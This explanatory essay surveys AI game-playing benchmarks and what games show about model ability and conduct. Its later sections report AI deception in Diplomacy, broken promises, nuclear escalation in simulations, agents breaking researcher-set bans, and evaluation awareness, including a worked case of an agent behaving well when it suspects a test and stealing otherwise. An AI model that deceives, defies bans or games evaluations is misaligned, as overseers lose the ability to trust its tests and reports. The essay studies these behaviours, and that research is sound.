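In 2026 Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued that AI's victories in games had given a misleading impression of progress. *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, an account by his engineering school, NYU Tandon, describes their objections to three kinds of system. Agents trained by reinforcement learning may need millions or billions of practice games, and they become so closely fitted to those games that new colours or positions on the screen can make them useless. Programs that search through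 future moves need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models can do well at famous games, but often only with custom software that reads the game, manages their memory and carries out their actions.

They attribute the language models' weakness to the fact that these models learn from text, not from sequences of game states and actions. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they expect a language model to face "almost certain failure" in a game it has not seen before. They propose a demanding test in which a system must be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam, a large online shop for computer games, or on Apple's App Store. It may practise each game only for as long as a person would need, which NYU Tandon puts at perhaps tens of hours.

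NYU Tandon's account also concludes that an AI that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world. The paper's own example of programming counts against this. Togelius and colleagues describe programming as a kind of game, with clear rules and quick feedback, and say that models have effectively mastered it through extensive training. People pay for programming, so a model can do valuable work while failing at new games. Such failures may mean only that a model needs training for each kind of job, not that it can't do the jobs.

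### Four agents in Minecraft

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, describe a result that goes against much of this argument. They put four copies of Google DeepMind's general-purpose coding agent into a newly generated Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon. Minecraft is a survival game rather than a strategy game, but reaching the dragon takes a long chain of dependent steps. Players have to make tools, collect materials in a dangerous second world, find an underground stronghold and open the portal inside it. They must then deal with ten crystals that heal the dragon.

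Each agent acted by writing short JavaScript programs, such as one that walks to a place and mines all the iron nearby. Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, ran each program and returned text describing what happened. The instructions contained no strategy. The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

Some of the play was impressive. To find the stronghold, one agent threw two items that fly toward it, each from a different place, and calculated where their paths would cross. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and only 43 metres from the portal room. The agents did much worse against the dragon. It killed them 69 times, and only about eight hours after the portal opened did one agent point out that the crystals were healing the dragon. Gemini had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, and guides to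 the game explain the crystals, so this may be another case, as in NetHack, of a model failing to use what it learned in training.

The agents had no training designed for Minecraft, so the objection about tuning to one game doesn't apply to them. The objection about custom software partly applies, because people wrote Mineflayer and its pathfinding plugin specifically for Minecraft. Mineflayer gave the agents exact data on the blocks around them, including those hidden behind solid rock, and the plugin planned their routes. But neither contains any strategy, and the agents built their own tools on top, including one that kept a character afloat in water. A single Claude Opus 5 agent had already killed the dragon in September on a harder setting, though with more help, from 37 high-level Minecraft tools.

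*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had written its own harness for the game without Kenny's help and won on its third attempt. In January, Kenny had believed that a language model could finish NetHack only with a meticulously handmade harness, and the best model in the 2024 tests had got less than 2% of the way through. Astra played "open book", with access to the game's source code, which is more help than most human players allow themselves. Still, the harness counts as part of Astra's ability because Astra wrote it, which would not be true of a harness written by an engineer.

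The Minecraft agents also did well partly because they could treat the game as a programming task, and Togelius and colleagues agree that programming is the one "game" models have mastered. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

They also describe only one run, on Easy difficulty. It was the first they launched, so they didn't select it from several attempts, but a team that wins only 20% of its runs could also have won its first. The model fees came to about $520 at list prices, so ten more runs would cost around $5,200 and allow at least a rough estimate of the success rate. Comparisons with people should also count the time of all four agents, which played for 27 hours and used about 109 player-hours, while the typical player finishes the main game in 45 hours.

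### When the model has read the strategy guide

The Minecraft run does not test the second claim, about unfamiliar games, because Gemini's training data included so much about Minecraft. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes a test's content. Contamination barely weakens the first claim, since human champions also read strategy guides. But a model trained on ten thousand pages about one game may play badly in a game no one has written about.

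Slay the Spire shows how hard it is to separate skill from prior reading. In this strategy game the player climbs a tower, fighting with a deck of cards and adding to it along the way. The game came out nearly a decade ago, and players have written about it at length. Simon Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that frontier models could barely beat it a few months earlier and now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from October, give more of the results, along with estimates for the best human players:

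| Game and setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Top human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, base difficulty | 98% | Not given | Not given |
| Original, hardest difficulty | 17% | 20% | About 85% |
| Sequel, hardest difficulty | 35% | Not given | About 95% |

The sequel came out in 2026, so the models' training data contained much less about it. Astra won 35% of its games in the sequel and 17% in the original, but these rates are hard to compare directly because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Astra won 37% as often as the best people in the sequel and 20% as often in the original. If its skill came mostly from training on text about the original, we would expect it to fall further behind people in the sequel. The two games are similar, though, so this is evidence about a related game rather than a wholly new one.

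A program trained only for Slay the Spire does far better than the language models at the hardest setting. *Amber Eye*, by the developer 8e9f, describes a neural network that started with almost no knowledge of the rules, played about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer, and then won 90 of 100 test games with one of the game's characters. At an hour a game, a person would need more than 1,500 years of continuous play to play that many. The language models' lower scores are still better evidence of general ability, because nothing suggests that Amber Eye could play anything else. Togelius and colleagues' point about narrow expertise still holds for such systems.

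A researcher who can't wait for a sequel can alter the game. Renaming the units removes words that might prompt a model to recall advice. Changing a rule makes some of that advice wrong. It is best to test each change separately and then both together, from the same starting positions.

Suppose a researcher tests an agent on altered versions of Freeciv, a game in which granaries help cities grow and libraries speed up research. One version renames the granary "tolvik" but keeps its effect. Another keeps both names but swaps the buildings' effects, and the instructions clearly explain the swap. The agent wins 60% of games in the original, 57% with the new name and 35% with the swapped effects. If the log shows that, after the swap, it still builds granaries whenever it is trying to grow its cities, it is following remembered advice instead of the rules it was given.

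The altered game might also be harder. To check, the researcher needs a comparison player with nothing to remember, such as a search program that reads the new rules directly. If that player's win rate also falls by 25 points, memory isn't the explanation. When units are renamed, some of the loss may come from missing information, because a new player can guess that an archer shoots from a distance but can guess nothing about a "tolvik". Calling the archer a "slinger" would avoid this. A model may also recognise the game from its structure despite the new names, so a small drop doesn't rule out contamination.

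### Games without guides

The cleanest way to avoid strategy guides is to use a game that has none. An article in Scientific American suggests giving AI players the rules, in ordinary English, only when play begins. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Togelius helped create, uses a special language for describing games so that researchers can produce new arcade-style ones quickly.

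ARC-AGI-3 provides players with even less information. Its small, abstract, turn-based games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on games that the organisation doesn't publish. These scores are consistent with the prediction of almost certain failure.

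Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward, and 99.9% in one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. Neither harness includes an explanation of any of the games. ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra in the second harness used fewer actions than the median for the people who finished that level.

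Astra therefore learned these games from less experience than a typical successful person needed, which Togelius and colleagues thought models could not do. However, ARC Prize publishes some example games, so a developer could train a model on similar puzzles without seeing the ones in the test. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed mechanics, no chance and definite goals. Civilization, by contrast, has chance, rivals who change their plans, and several possible goals.

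Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, is closer to a strategy game. A player builds a deck, explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that models' scores stayed flat even over 30 playthroughs, and that the models kept returning to a few kinds of deck when they should have been trying others.

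That finding is already out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models since Astra have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best humans. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* reports that three still newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten playthroughs.

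Ten playthroughs would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, so for this one game the best models come close to the standard Togelius and colleagues set, learning a new game in about the time a person needs. The conditions were favourable, since the models had the full rulebook and a text interface and played only the opening part of the campaign, but the people they competed with had the same conditions.

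Part of Astra's jump came from a single card that lets a player bypass much of the game's travel and fatigue. The best human player had found it too. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of "one weird trick". Its published score for Astra now comes from games without the card.

These results contradict the prediction of almost certain failure, but the 100-game challenge remains unmet. Nobody has shown a model learning a large and varied set of commercial games, through the screen, in the time a person takes. ARC-AGI-3's games are small, Earthborne Rangers is one game played through text, and the Minecraft agents received exact data about a world they had already read about. Many of the most famous victories, including AlphaStar's and OpenAI Five's, came from agents that could play only one game.

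### Why a failure proves less than a success

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with no change in the model or the kind of game. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that more than a third of the test was too hard for Astra. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why such conclusions are unsafe. When a model completes a task, we know it can do that task under those conditions, which sets a lower bound on its ability. Failure does not set an upper bound, because the model might have succeeded with a different prompt, harness or round of training.

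Their main example comes from computer security. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several.

Game scores can also depend on how the test is set up. In ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. In the other harness, it never fell below 96.7%. Scores in Earthborne Rangers depended even on when the software condensed a long conversation into a summary. With earlier summaries, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. If Epoch AI had used either setting for every model, it would have underrated one of these two.

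Researchers can learn more from a model's failure by giving the model more help and seeing whether it still fails. Benchmarks such as *Lmgame-Bench* make this easier by letting them switch perception, memory and reasoning aids on and off. Epoch AI gave models a strategy guide for Earthborne Rangers, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, and at first took this as a sign that the models could hardly use good advice. A more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions later improved scores by more, so some of the original shortfall had come from the first guide.

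The Minecraft run shows that four agents with exact map data can kill the dragon on Easy difficulty, but not that one agent could do it using only what is on the screen. Barnett and Thiergart warn that it is often unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

Their argument concerns dangerous abilities, where a hidden skill could cause great harm, so a model's failure to show the skill in a test is little reassurance. A company choosing an agent for a job only needs to know whether this agent, with this harness, will do the work. If the agent fails a fair trial of that work, the company can rule it out, even if the model might have succeeded with a better harness.

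### What StarSkirmish measures

Testing the third claim, that an agent that does well in a game would also plan well elsewhere, requires results from outside the game. One approach is to check whether models that score well in the game also score well on other tests. McPheeters published such a comparison in October 2026 for StarSkirmish, the contest in which models write programs that play StarCraft: Brood War.

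Each model starts its hour with a program that can only mine. It also gets the source code of three simple demonstration programs, a combat simulator and a map analyser. It can read detailed accounts of its practice games, but it has no internet access. Whatever is in its folder when the hour ends becomes its entry.

Each model writes five programs, and each program plays 13 fixed opponents: the three demonstration programs and ten competitive ones that people wrote. It plays each opponent six times on each of three maps, for a total of 234 games per program and 1,170 per model. A model's score is the average win rate of its five programs.

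Repeating the hour-long run matters because the quality of the program a model writes can vary widely between runs. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst programs were 18 points apart, while its average was within two points of Claude Opus 5.5's and Claude Fable 5.1's. With one run each, any of the three could have come out ahead by luck.

GPT-6 Astra came first but won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, the three strongest human-written programs. The time limit may partly explain the low win rate, since McPheeters had noted in the September results that models now benefit from working longer than an hour. The conditions were otherwise easier than in real tournaments between programs, which use more varied maps.

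McPheeters then compared the nine models' StarSkirmish scores with their scores on other benchmarks, using a rank correlation, which is around 0 when two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was only 0.26 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into a general score. It was much higher with two other tests, one made of olympiad programming problems in C++ and one of unusual machine-learning coding tasks.

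Nine models are too few to show that StarCraft programming has little to do with general intelligence. A correlation of 0.26 among nine models has a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or negative. Most of the nine were also leading models with similar general scores, so small chance differences can change their order.

McPheeters suggests that developers have tuned their models for the best-known benchmarks, while results on less familiar tests of long and difficult coding still agree with one another. That could explain why StarSkirmish results closely tracked those of Terminal-Bench, a popular coding test, in September but not in October. But the models tested, the harnesses, the reasoning effort and the scoring method also changed between those months, so tuning is only one possible reason.

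The link with olympiad programming gives the best clue to what StarSkirmish measures. Both tests require correct C++ under time pressure. StarSkirmish adds a long cycle of testing and repair, in which a model must choose useful practice opponents and work out from the records why its program lost. It measures strategic thinking only to the extent that a model can turn a strategy into working code within the hour. The programs play all the games, so StarSkirmish doesn't measure the model's judgement during play.

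To help separate strategy from programming, an expert could give every model the same written plan before the hour starts, covering what to build, when to attack and how to respond to each common opening. If the models' scores then bunched together, differences in strategy had caused the earlier gaps. If the order and the gaps stayed the same, the contest had mostly been measuring programming skill.

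### From games to other work

Faldor and colleagues write that complex software engineering and business tasks demand the same long-range coding and coordination as their Minecraft run. The run does resemble such tasks, since the agents kept notes, repaired their own code and divided the work for more than a day. But the study includes no business task, so the resemblance is only a reason to run a further test.

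Epoch AI has both game and work results for some of the same models. In a newsletter, Mantell and Stewart suggest that a model that does well at Slay the Spire may be better prepared for computer-based work, because the game requires it to click the right things on a screen and play for long stretches without help. The newsletter also reports on 11 tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics, building data tools and planning research. Six models each received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt per task.

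Astra, which wins 98% of Slay the Spire runs at base difficulty, roughly tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1. Neither reliably met the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer versions of both still fell short.

The models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis, and worst on open-ended jobs such as designing an informative experiment. This is possibly because it is always clear in Slay the Spire which cards a player may use and whether the player has won, whereas a researcher has to decide what a good result would look like. Astra was near the top in both the game and the work, so the results are consistent with a connection between the two, but they also show that winning at Slay the Spire isn't enough to qualify a model for the work.

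Showing that game scores correlate with performance elsewhere would take more models than most studies include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between a game and an outside task, a researcher needs about 29 models, and more if many of them are closely related. The researcher should also measure programming and general ability separately. If the game score doesn't improve predictions of planning once those are taken into account, the game isn't needed for that purpose.

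Google DeepMind makes a different kind of claim when it credits its research on games with leading to AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The game-playing agents didn't learn any biology, and AlphaGo can't predict a protein's shape. If the claim is right, the researchers carried over their knowledge of how to build and train large neural networks.

Methods can move from one problem to another. Amber Eye uses the approach of AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and OpenAI reused its Dota 2 training algorithms for a robotic hand. The link to AlphaFold is looser. AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, not from self-play, and other groups were also applying neural networks to proteins. DeepMind's experience with games may have made the company faster or more ambitious, but nobody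 can test what would have happened without it. The case would be stronger if researchers identified the techniques that AlphaFold took from the game programs and measured how much less accurate it becomes without them.

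## What conduct in a game says about conduct outside it

*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* describes one early game of Civilization VI in which an agent running on Claude spent about 50 turns preparing nuclear strikes on the French city of Toulouse. The agent was winning by the midgame, with a trade network that dominated the map, allies on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had been spreading for about a hundred turns before the agent noticed, and by then the agent had no peaceful way to stop it. On turn 305 it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear devices, but France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

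Claude may tend to escalate when it is losing, and might do something comparable if it had real power. Alternatively, it may have been trying to win a game that included nuclear weapons and used them when it ran out of other ideas, as many human players do. The account gives some support to the second explanation, because the agent tried other responses first and its tools for them failed. An agent will look more warlike if its peaceful options don't work. The set-up can also encourage aggression in less obvious ways, as the tiny maps may have done in Vox Deorum.

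The difficulty goes beyond this one game. Civilization permits conquest and Diplomacy practically requires bluffing, so harmless players do these things too.

### How much a strike should change our minds

An observation supports a suspicion only to the extent that the observation is more likely if the suspicion is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio.

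Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is harmful, meaning that it would do serious damage outside the game if it had the chance. Suppose also that harmful agents would launch a nuclear strike in 70% of games like this one, and harmless agents in 60%. All these numbers are invented. After seeing a strike, the researcher should put the chance that the agent is harmful at:

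0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.07 / 0.61 ≈ 11.5%

The strike has hardly changed anything, because the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. Now suppose the researcher explicitly bans nuclear weapons, and that harmful agents would break the ban in 20% of games and harmless ones in 1%. If the agent breaks it, the chance becomes:

0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.02 / 0.029 ≈ 69%

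A harmful agent breaks the ban much less often than it launches a permitted strike, but breaking the ban is far stronger evidence that an agent is harmful, because harmless agents almost never do it.

The 69% depends heavily on the assumption that harmless agents break the ban in only 1% of games. If they forget the ban and break it in 5% of games, the figure falls to about 31%. Forgetting is a realistic worry, since the Civilization VI agents often neglected checks that their playbook recommended. Researchers therefore need to measure how often agents break a ban by mistake.

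Obedience is weaker evidence. One game in which the agent obeys the ban lowers the suspicion only from 10% to about 8%. Ten such games would lower it to about 1.3% if each were an independent test. But they aren't independent if the agent behaves well in all ten for the same reason, such as recognising that someone is testing it.

### Promises in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. Nothing forces them to keep their promises, so researchers often use the game to study honesty.

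Meta's researchers reported in 2022 that Cicero had played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored more than double its human opponents' average. One part of the system planned moves for Cicero and its partners, and a language model wrote messages to fit those plans. Its developers wanted it to be largely honest, but Cicero kept revising its plans, so it could make a promise that matched its current plan and break it when the plan changed.

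Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed Cicero's honesty in *AI Deception* (2024). In their main example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move against England. It then offered to support England, and told Germany once England believed the offer. A change of plan can't explain the false offer, because Cicero had already made the agreement with Germany. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between people and Cicero for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), and concluded that it won through strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Both papers can be right, since a program may occasionally deceive people and still be worse at deception than they are.

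Even a proven lie would be weak evidence of how Cicero would behave outside Diplomacy, because Cicero could do nothing except play that game. Park and colleagues also describe a falsehood that had no obvious use in the game. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Cicero had learned to write by training on human players' messages, so it was probably imitating the kind of excuse they give.

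The question matters more for general-purpose models, because the same model may negotiate for Austria in one conversation and for a customer in the next. In their Diplomacy study, Duffy and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o find the promises each model made while playing France in eight games and compare them with its later actions. Kimi-K2 broke its promises at a similar rate from game to game, while the other three models varied more, which suggests that their betrayals depended on the situation. Kimi-K2 also offered to join attacks twice as often as the others did, and such offers may be harder to keep than promises to stay neutral. A fair comparison of honesty would therefore use broken promises of the same kind.

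A mismatch between words and actions can also come from a change of mind. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a game about sustainability said they would do next turn with what they did. Their declarations were false 44% of the time when their instructions did not permit lying and 65% of the time when they did. Most of the false declarations were bluffs or diversions. Backstabbing made up only about 0.4% to 2% of all declarations, and permission to lie hardly affected that share.

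Two other studies look for intent more directly. *When Agents Lie* (2026) gives each agent a private planning stage, which helps to distinguish a promise the agent never meant to keep from one it later abandoned. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests whether nine frontier models keep commitments they announce publicly. A language-model judge scores the agent's reasoning in 20,428 cases where an agent broke its commitment. It gives the lowest score when the agent never mentioned its announcement, and higher scores when the agent used words such as "betray" or reasoned that nobody could see its choice. A count of broken promises doesn't distinguish an agent that forgot its promise from one that calculated it could get away with breaking it, though the two need different remedies.

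### Counting harm in text adventures

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that covers a wider range of conduct. It consists of 134 text adventures, with more than half a million scenes in total, in which the player chooses what a character does next. The researchers used a language model to label the scenes for conduct such as deception, physical harm and the pursuit of power. An agent scores points by reaching goals in the story, and the benchmark separately counts the harm the agent does.

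Agents that Pan and colleagues trained to maximise points did more harm than players choosing at random. The random player is a useful comparison because some stories are so violent that any player will do some harm. The researchers also steered language-model agents towards less harmful choices, though this lowered the agents' scores.

However, each story's writer decided which choices to reward. If a writer rewarded betrayal because it makes a better story, an agent that learns to betray has learned what that writer rewards. It may have learned something more general too, but showing that would require testing it in stories that reward honesty, and then on tasks that aren't stories.

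Later work with text adventures has partly moved on to other questions. The Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* (2025) mainly tests whether models can solve problems over a long session without outside tools, using 25 classic games that can take people more than 30 hours. Research on conduct increasingly uses games in which the model faces other agents, including simulated nuclear crises.

### Nuclear crises in 2026

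Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents.

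That rule can easily make a log misleading. In one game GPT-5.2 signalled a large nuclear campaign on turn 19 and chose exactly that, but the accident rule escalated its choice to all-out nuclear war. Because the log of actions shows the all-out war, the model appears to have said one thing and done something far worse.

GPT-5.2 also escalated much further when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it won six of eight, and its typical peak on the escalation scale rose from 175, a little above nuclear signalling, to 900, beyond the threat of strategic strikes. Payne suspects that safety training made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. However, the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, which may have contributed.

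The games are too narrow to support the summary in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), "AI likes nukes (for now)". The scenarios assigned roles and urged action, and in one case Claude justified a strategic nuclear threat by citing its role as the aggressor and an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. No human players faced the same scenarios, so nobody knows how often people would have gone nuclear under these rules. The models' failure to make a single concession is harder to explain away, because they had eight ways to make one. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the models showed little horror at the prospect of nuclear war, although the simulation had reminded them of its consequences.

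*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) simplifies the problem to a single move. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a board game, and launching them guarantees victory with no risk of retaliation. In the most revealing version, the country is already certain to win, so a strike would only remove the opponent. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs of this version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The rules gave all three the same permission to launch, so the gap is evidence of a difference between the models, at least within this game.

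Small changes to the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model, though, so a single launch rate would not capture Sonnet's willingness to launch. When Touchent told Sonnet to write its analysis in English, which it was presumably doing already, its launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. When he gave it the same English prompt but told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked for advice without a game to win. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about real countries, 76 of them on escalation, and eight models chose from fixed lists of responses. In the escalation scenarios every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

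| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a long crisis against another model | Reached battlefield nuclear use in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move of a board game, where a strike guarantees victory | Launched in 100% of runs in English |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country on a single decision | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

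The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the game framing. Many of the advice questions may have offered less reason to use nuclear weapons. But anyone who took the 100% as a measure of GPT-5.2's general attitude to nuclear war would have predicted the third result very badly.

A model can even give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. One dramatic game, such as the one that ended with the destruction of Toulouse, may therefore be a poor guide even to what the agent would do if it played the same game again.

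### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that we can learn from tests how a model behaves in real use only if the test designers allow for the possibility that it understands its situation and reasons strategically about it. They also recommend using game theory to check the reasoning behind claims that a test shows a model is safe.

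A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose an agent would gain G by breaking a rule in real use, and would lose L if it broke the rule in a test and the researchers caught it. If it puts the chance of being in a test at q, breaking the rule pays when:

(1 − q) × G > q × L, or equivalently q < G / (G + L)

If L is four times G, the agent breaks the rule only when it thinks the chance of a test is below 20%. It might put that chance at 90% in a game of Civilization and behave perfectly, but put it at 5% while managing a company's accounts and steal. Even a thousand games in which the agent behaved well would not show that it would steal from the company.

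Awareness can distort the results in the other direction too. A harmless agent may destroy a city because it knows the city isn't real. Both errors are unusually likely in games, because an agent can easily tell from a prompt describing hexes and victory points that it is playing a game.

Researchers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes dilemmas, written from the point of view of people such as a defence minister negotiating over autonomous weapons. Another model read samples of reasoning from ten of the models, looking for cases where the model recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass. It found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average, and in no more than 2% for any model. This is mildly reassuring about those dilemmas, but a model can recognise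 a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Worlds that hide the test

If awareness of being tested spoils the test, one response is to build a simulated world whose inhabitants don't know it is simulated. Jacob Cannell proposed this in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox is a sealed simulation in which AI agents grow up and live together. Its designers keep out any knowledge of computers and simulations, for instance by setting it in something like the Middle Ages. They can then watch how different agent designs treat others when they gain power, keep the designs that care about others, and repeat the process with more capable agents.

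Testing an agent in a simulation it believes is real is attractive because the agent can't fake good behaviour for examiners it has never imagined. It would believe that any power it had over a simulated village was real. The designers could also run the same history many times, which no one can do with a real society, and a disaster would hurt nobody outside the simulation.

The main practical objection is that today's leading models learn from text that is full of references to computers, games and AI tests. Even without that text, a clever agent might notice odd regularities in its world and work out the truth. Replying to ozb, who had asked about a related idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that the most likely candidates for very advanced AI are already "out of the box", because companies have connected them to outside software. Training a new agent from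 scratch in a simulated village would be extremely expensive, and the agent would probably be far less useful than a model that had read the internet.

Even if the method works, an agent that behaved well while knowing nothing about computers would have to learn about them before people could use it. Once it learned that its whole life had been a test, it might reconsider much else. The designers could find out only by releasing it into the modern world, the step they had hoped to make safe. The agents' suffering might also matter if they were sophisticated enough for their kindness to matter.

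ozb's own proposal was to train agents among others of very different intelligence, so that each expects to meet a stronger one eventually and learns to treat weaker ones well. That might produce real consideration for the weak, or only caution about the strong. The two would look the same until an agent became confident that nobody stronger was left.

An ordinary offline game isn't a simbox, because a model can still recognise the game. Google DeepMind's EVE Online programme, for example, uses a private copy that keeps agents away from human players, but a model may have read about EVE.

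### Bans that cost the agent the game

A more practical approach is to keep the game and look for conduct that its rules don't excuse. Lying to France or breaking a treaty with it is a move in the game, so it is weak evidence of how an agent behaves elsewhere. Disobeying the researcher who set up the game, or lying to them about having attacked France, isn't a move in the game and would be much stronger evidence.

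The Toulouse game could become a test of this kind. A researcher would save the game before the strike, repair the tools for peaceful responses, and tell the agent not to use nuclear weapons even if that means losing. The software must still allow the strike, so that the agent can choose whether to obey. Obeying must also make the agent less likely to win. If a scripted player wins 80% of games from this save with nuclear weapons and 10% without them, the agent has a strong reason to break the ban.

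To test whether the agent breaks the ban to win or because it has lost track of the instruction, the researcher also prepares a saved game in which nuclear weapons wouldn't affect the result. Suppose the agent breaks the ban in 15% of games when doing so would help it win, and in 1% when it wouldn't. The prospect of winning then explains most of the violations. If the rate is 15% in both cases, the agent has probably forgotten or misunderstood the instruction, and repeating the ban every turn should lower both rates.

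Such a result would still be about obedience in a game. A model may take a ban on imaginary weapons less seriously than a ban on deleting a customer's files, so the next step is to change the setting.

### The same choice without the game

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two versions of a ten-round dilemma with the same payoffs. If both sides cooperate, each gets 3 points. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If neither does, each gets 1. The first version uses the standard game-theory name, Prisoner's Dilemma, and offers the choices "cooperate" and "defect". The second describes an interaction with another participant, whom the model can treat fairly or "exploit" for personal gain.

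A difference in results between the two versions would show that wording matters, but not which change in wording matters, because the second version both removes the familiar name and adds moral language. Testing all four combinations of including or omitting the name and the moral language would separate the two effects. Both existing versions also ask the model to maximise its points, so even the moral one sounds somewhat like a game.

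The models that Cobben and colleagues tested failed to choose the socially best action in 39% of cases, and the researchers list the prompt's framing as one of the causes. Framing affects people too. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people cooperated at different rates in the same dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. So a model that behaves differently when the label changes isn't necessarily hiding anything.

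Some abilities seem to depend less than conduct does on how a task is framed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gave models the same repeated games, presented either as plain games or as financial decisions by a chief executive. The main findings about how well the models worked out an opponent's strategy were the same in both versions. A game may therefore be a fair test of whether a model can predict a rival, even if it is a poor test of how the model would treat a rival outside the game.

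### Scoring the team

Most strategy games reward an agent for beating everyone else, so they give it few chances to be helpful. *The Alignment League Benchmark*, from Softmax, scores agents as teams instead. In its first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents on an asteroid gather resources, manage their energy and recover facilities from a hostile swarm, none of which an agent can do alone. They can communicate only by moving and by showing simple symbols such as hearts, so they have to make their intentions easy for others to understand.

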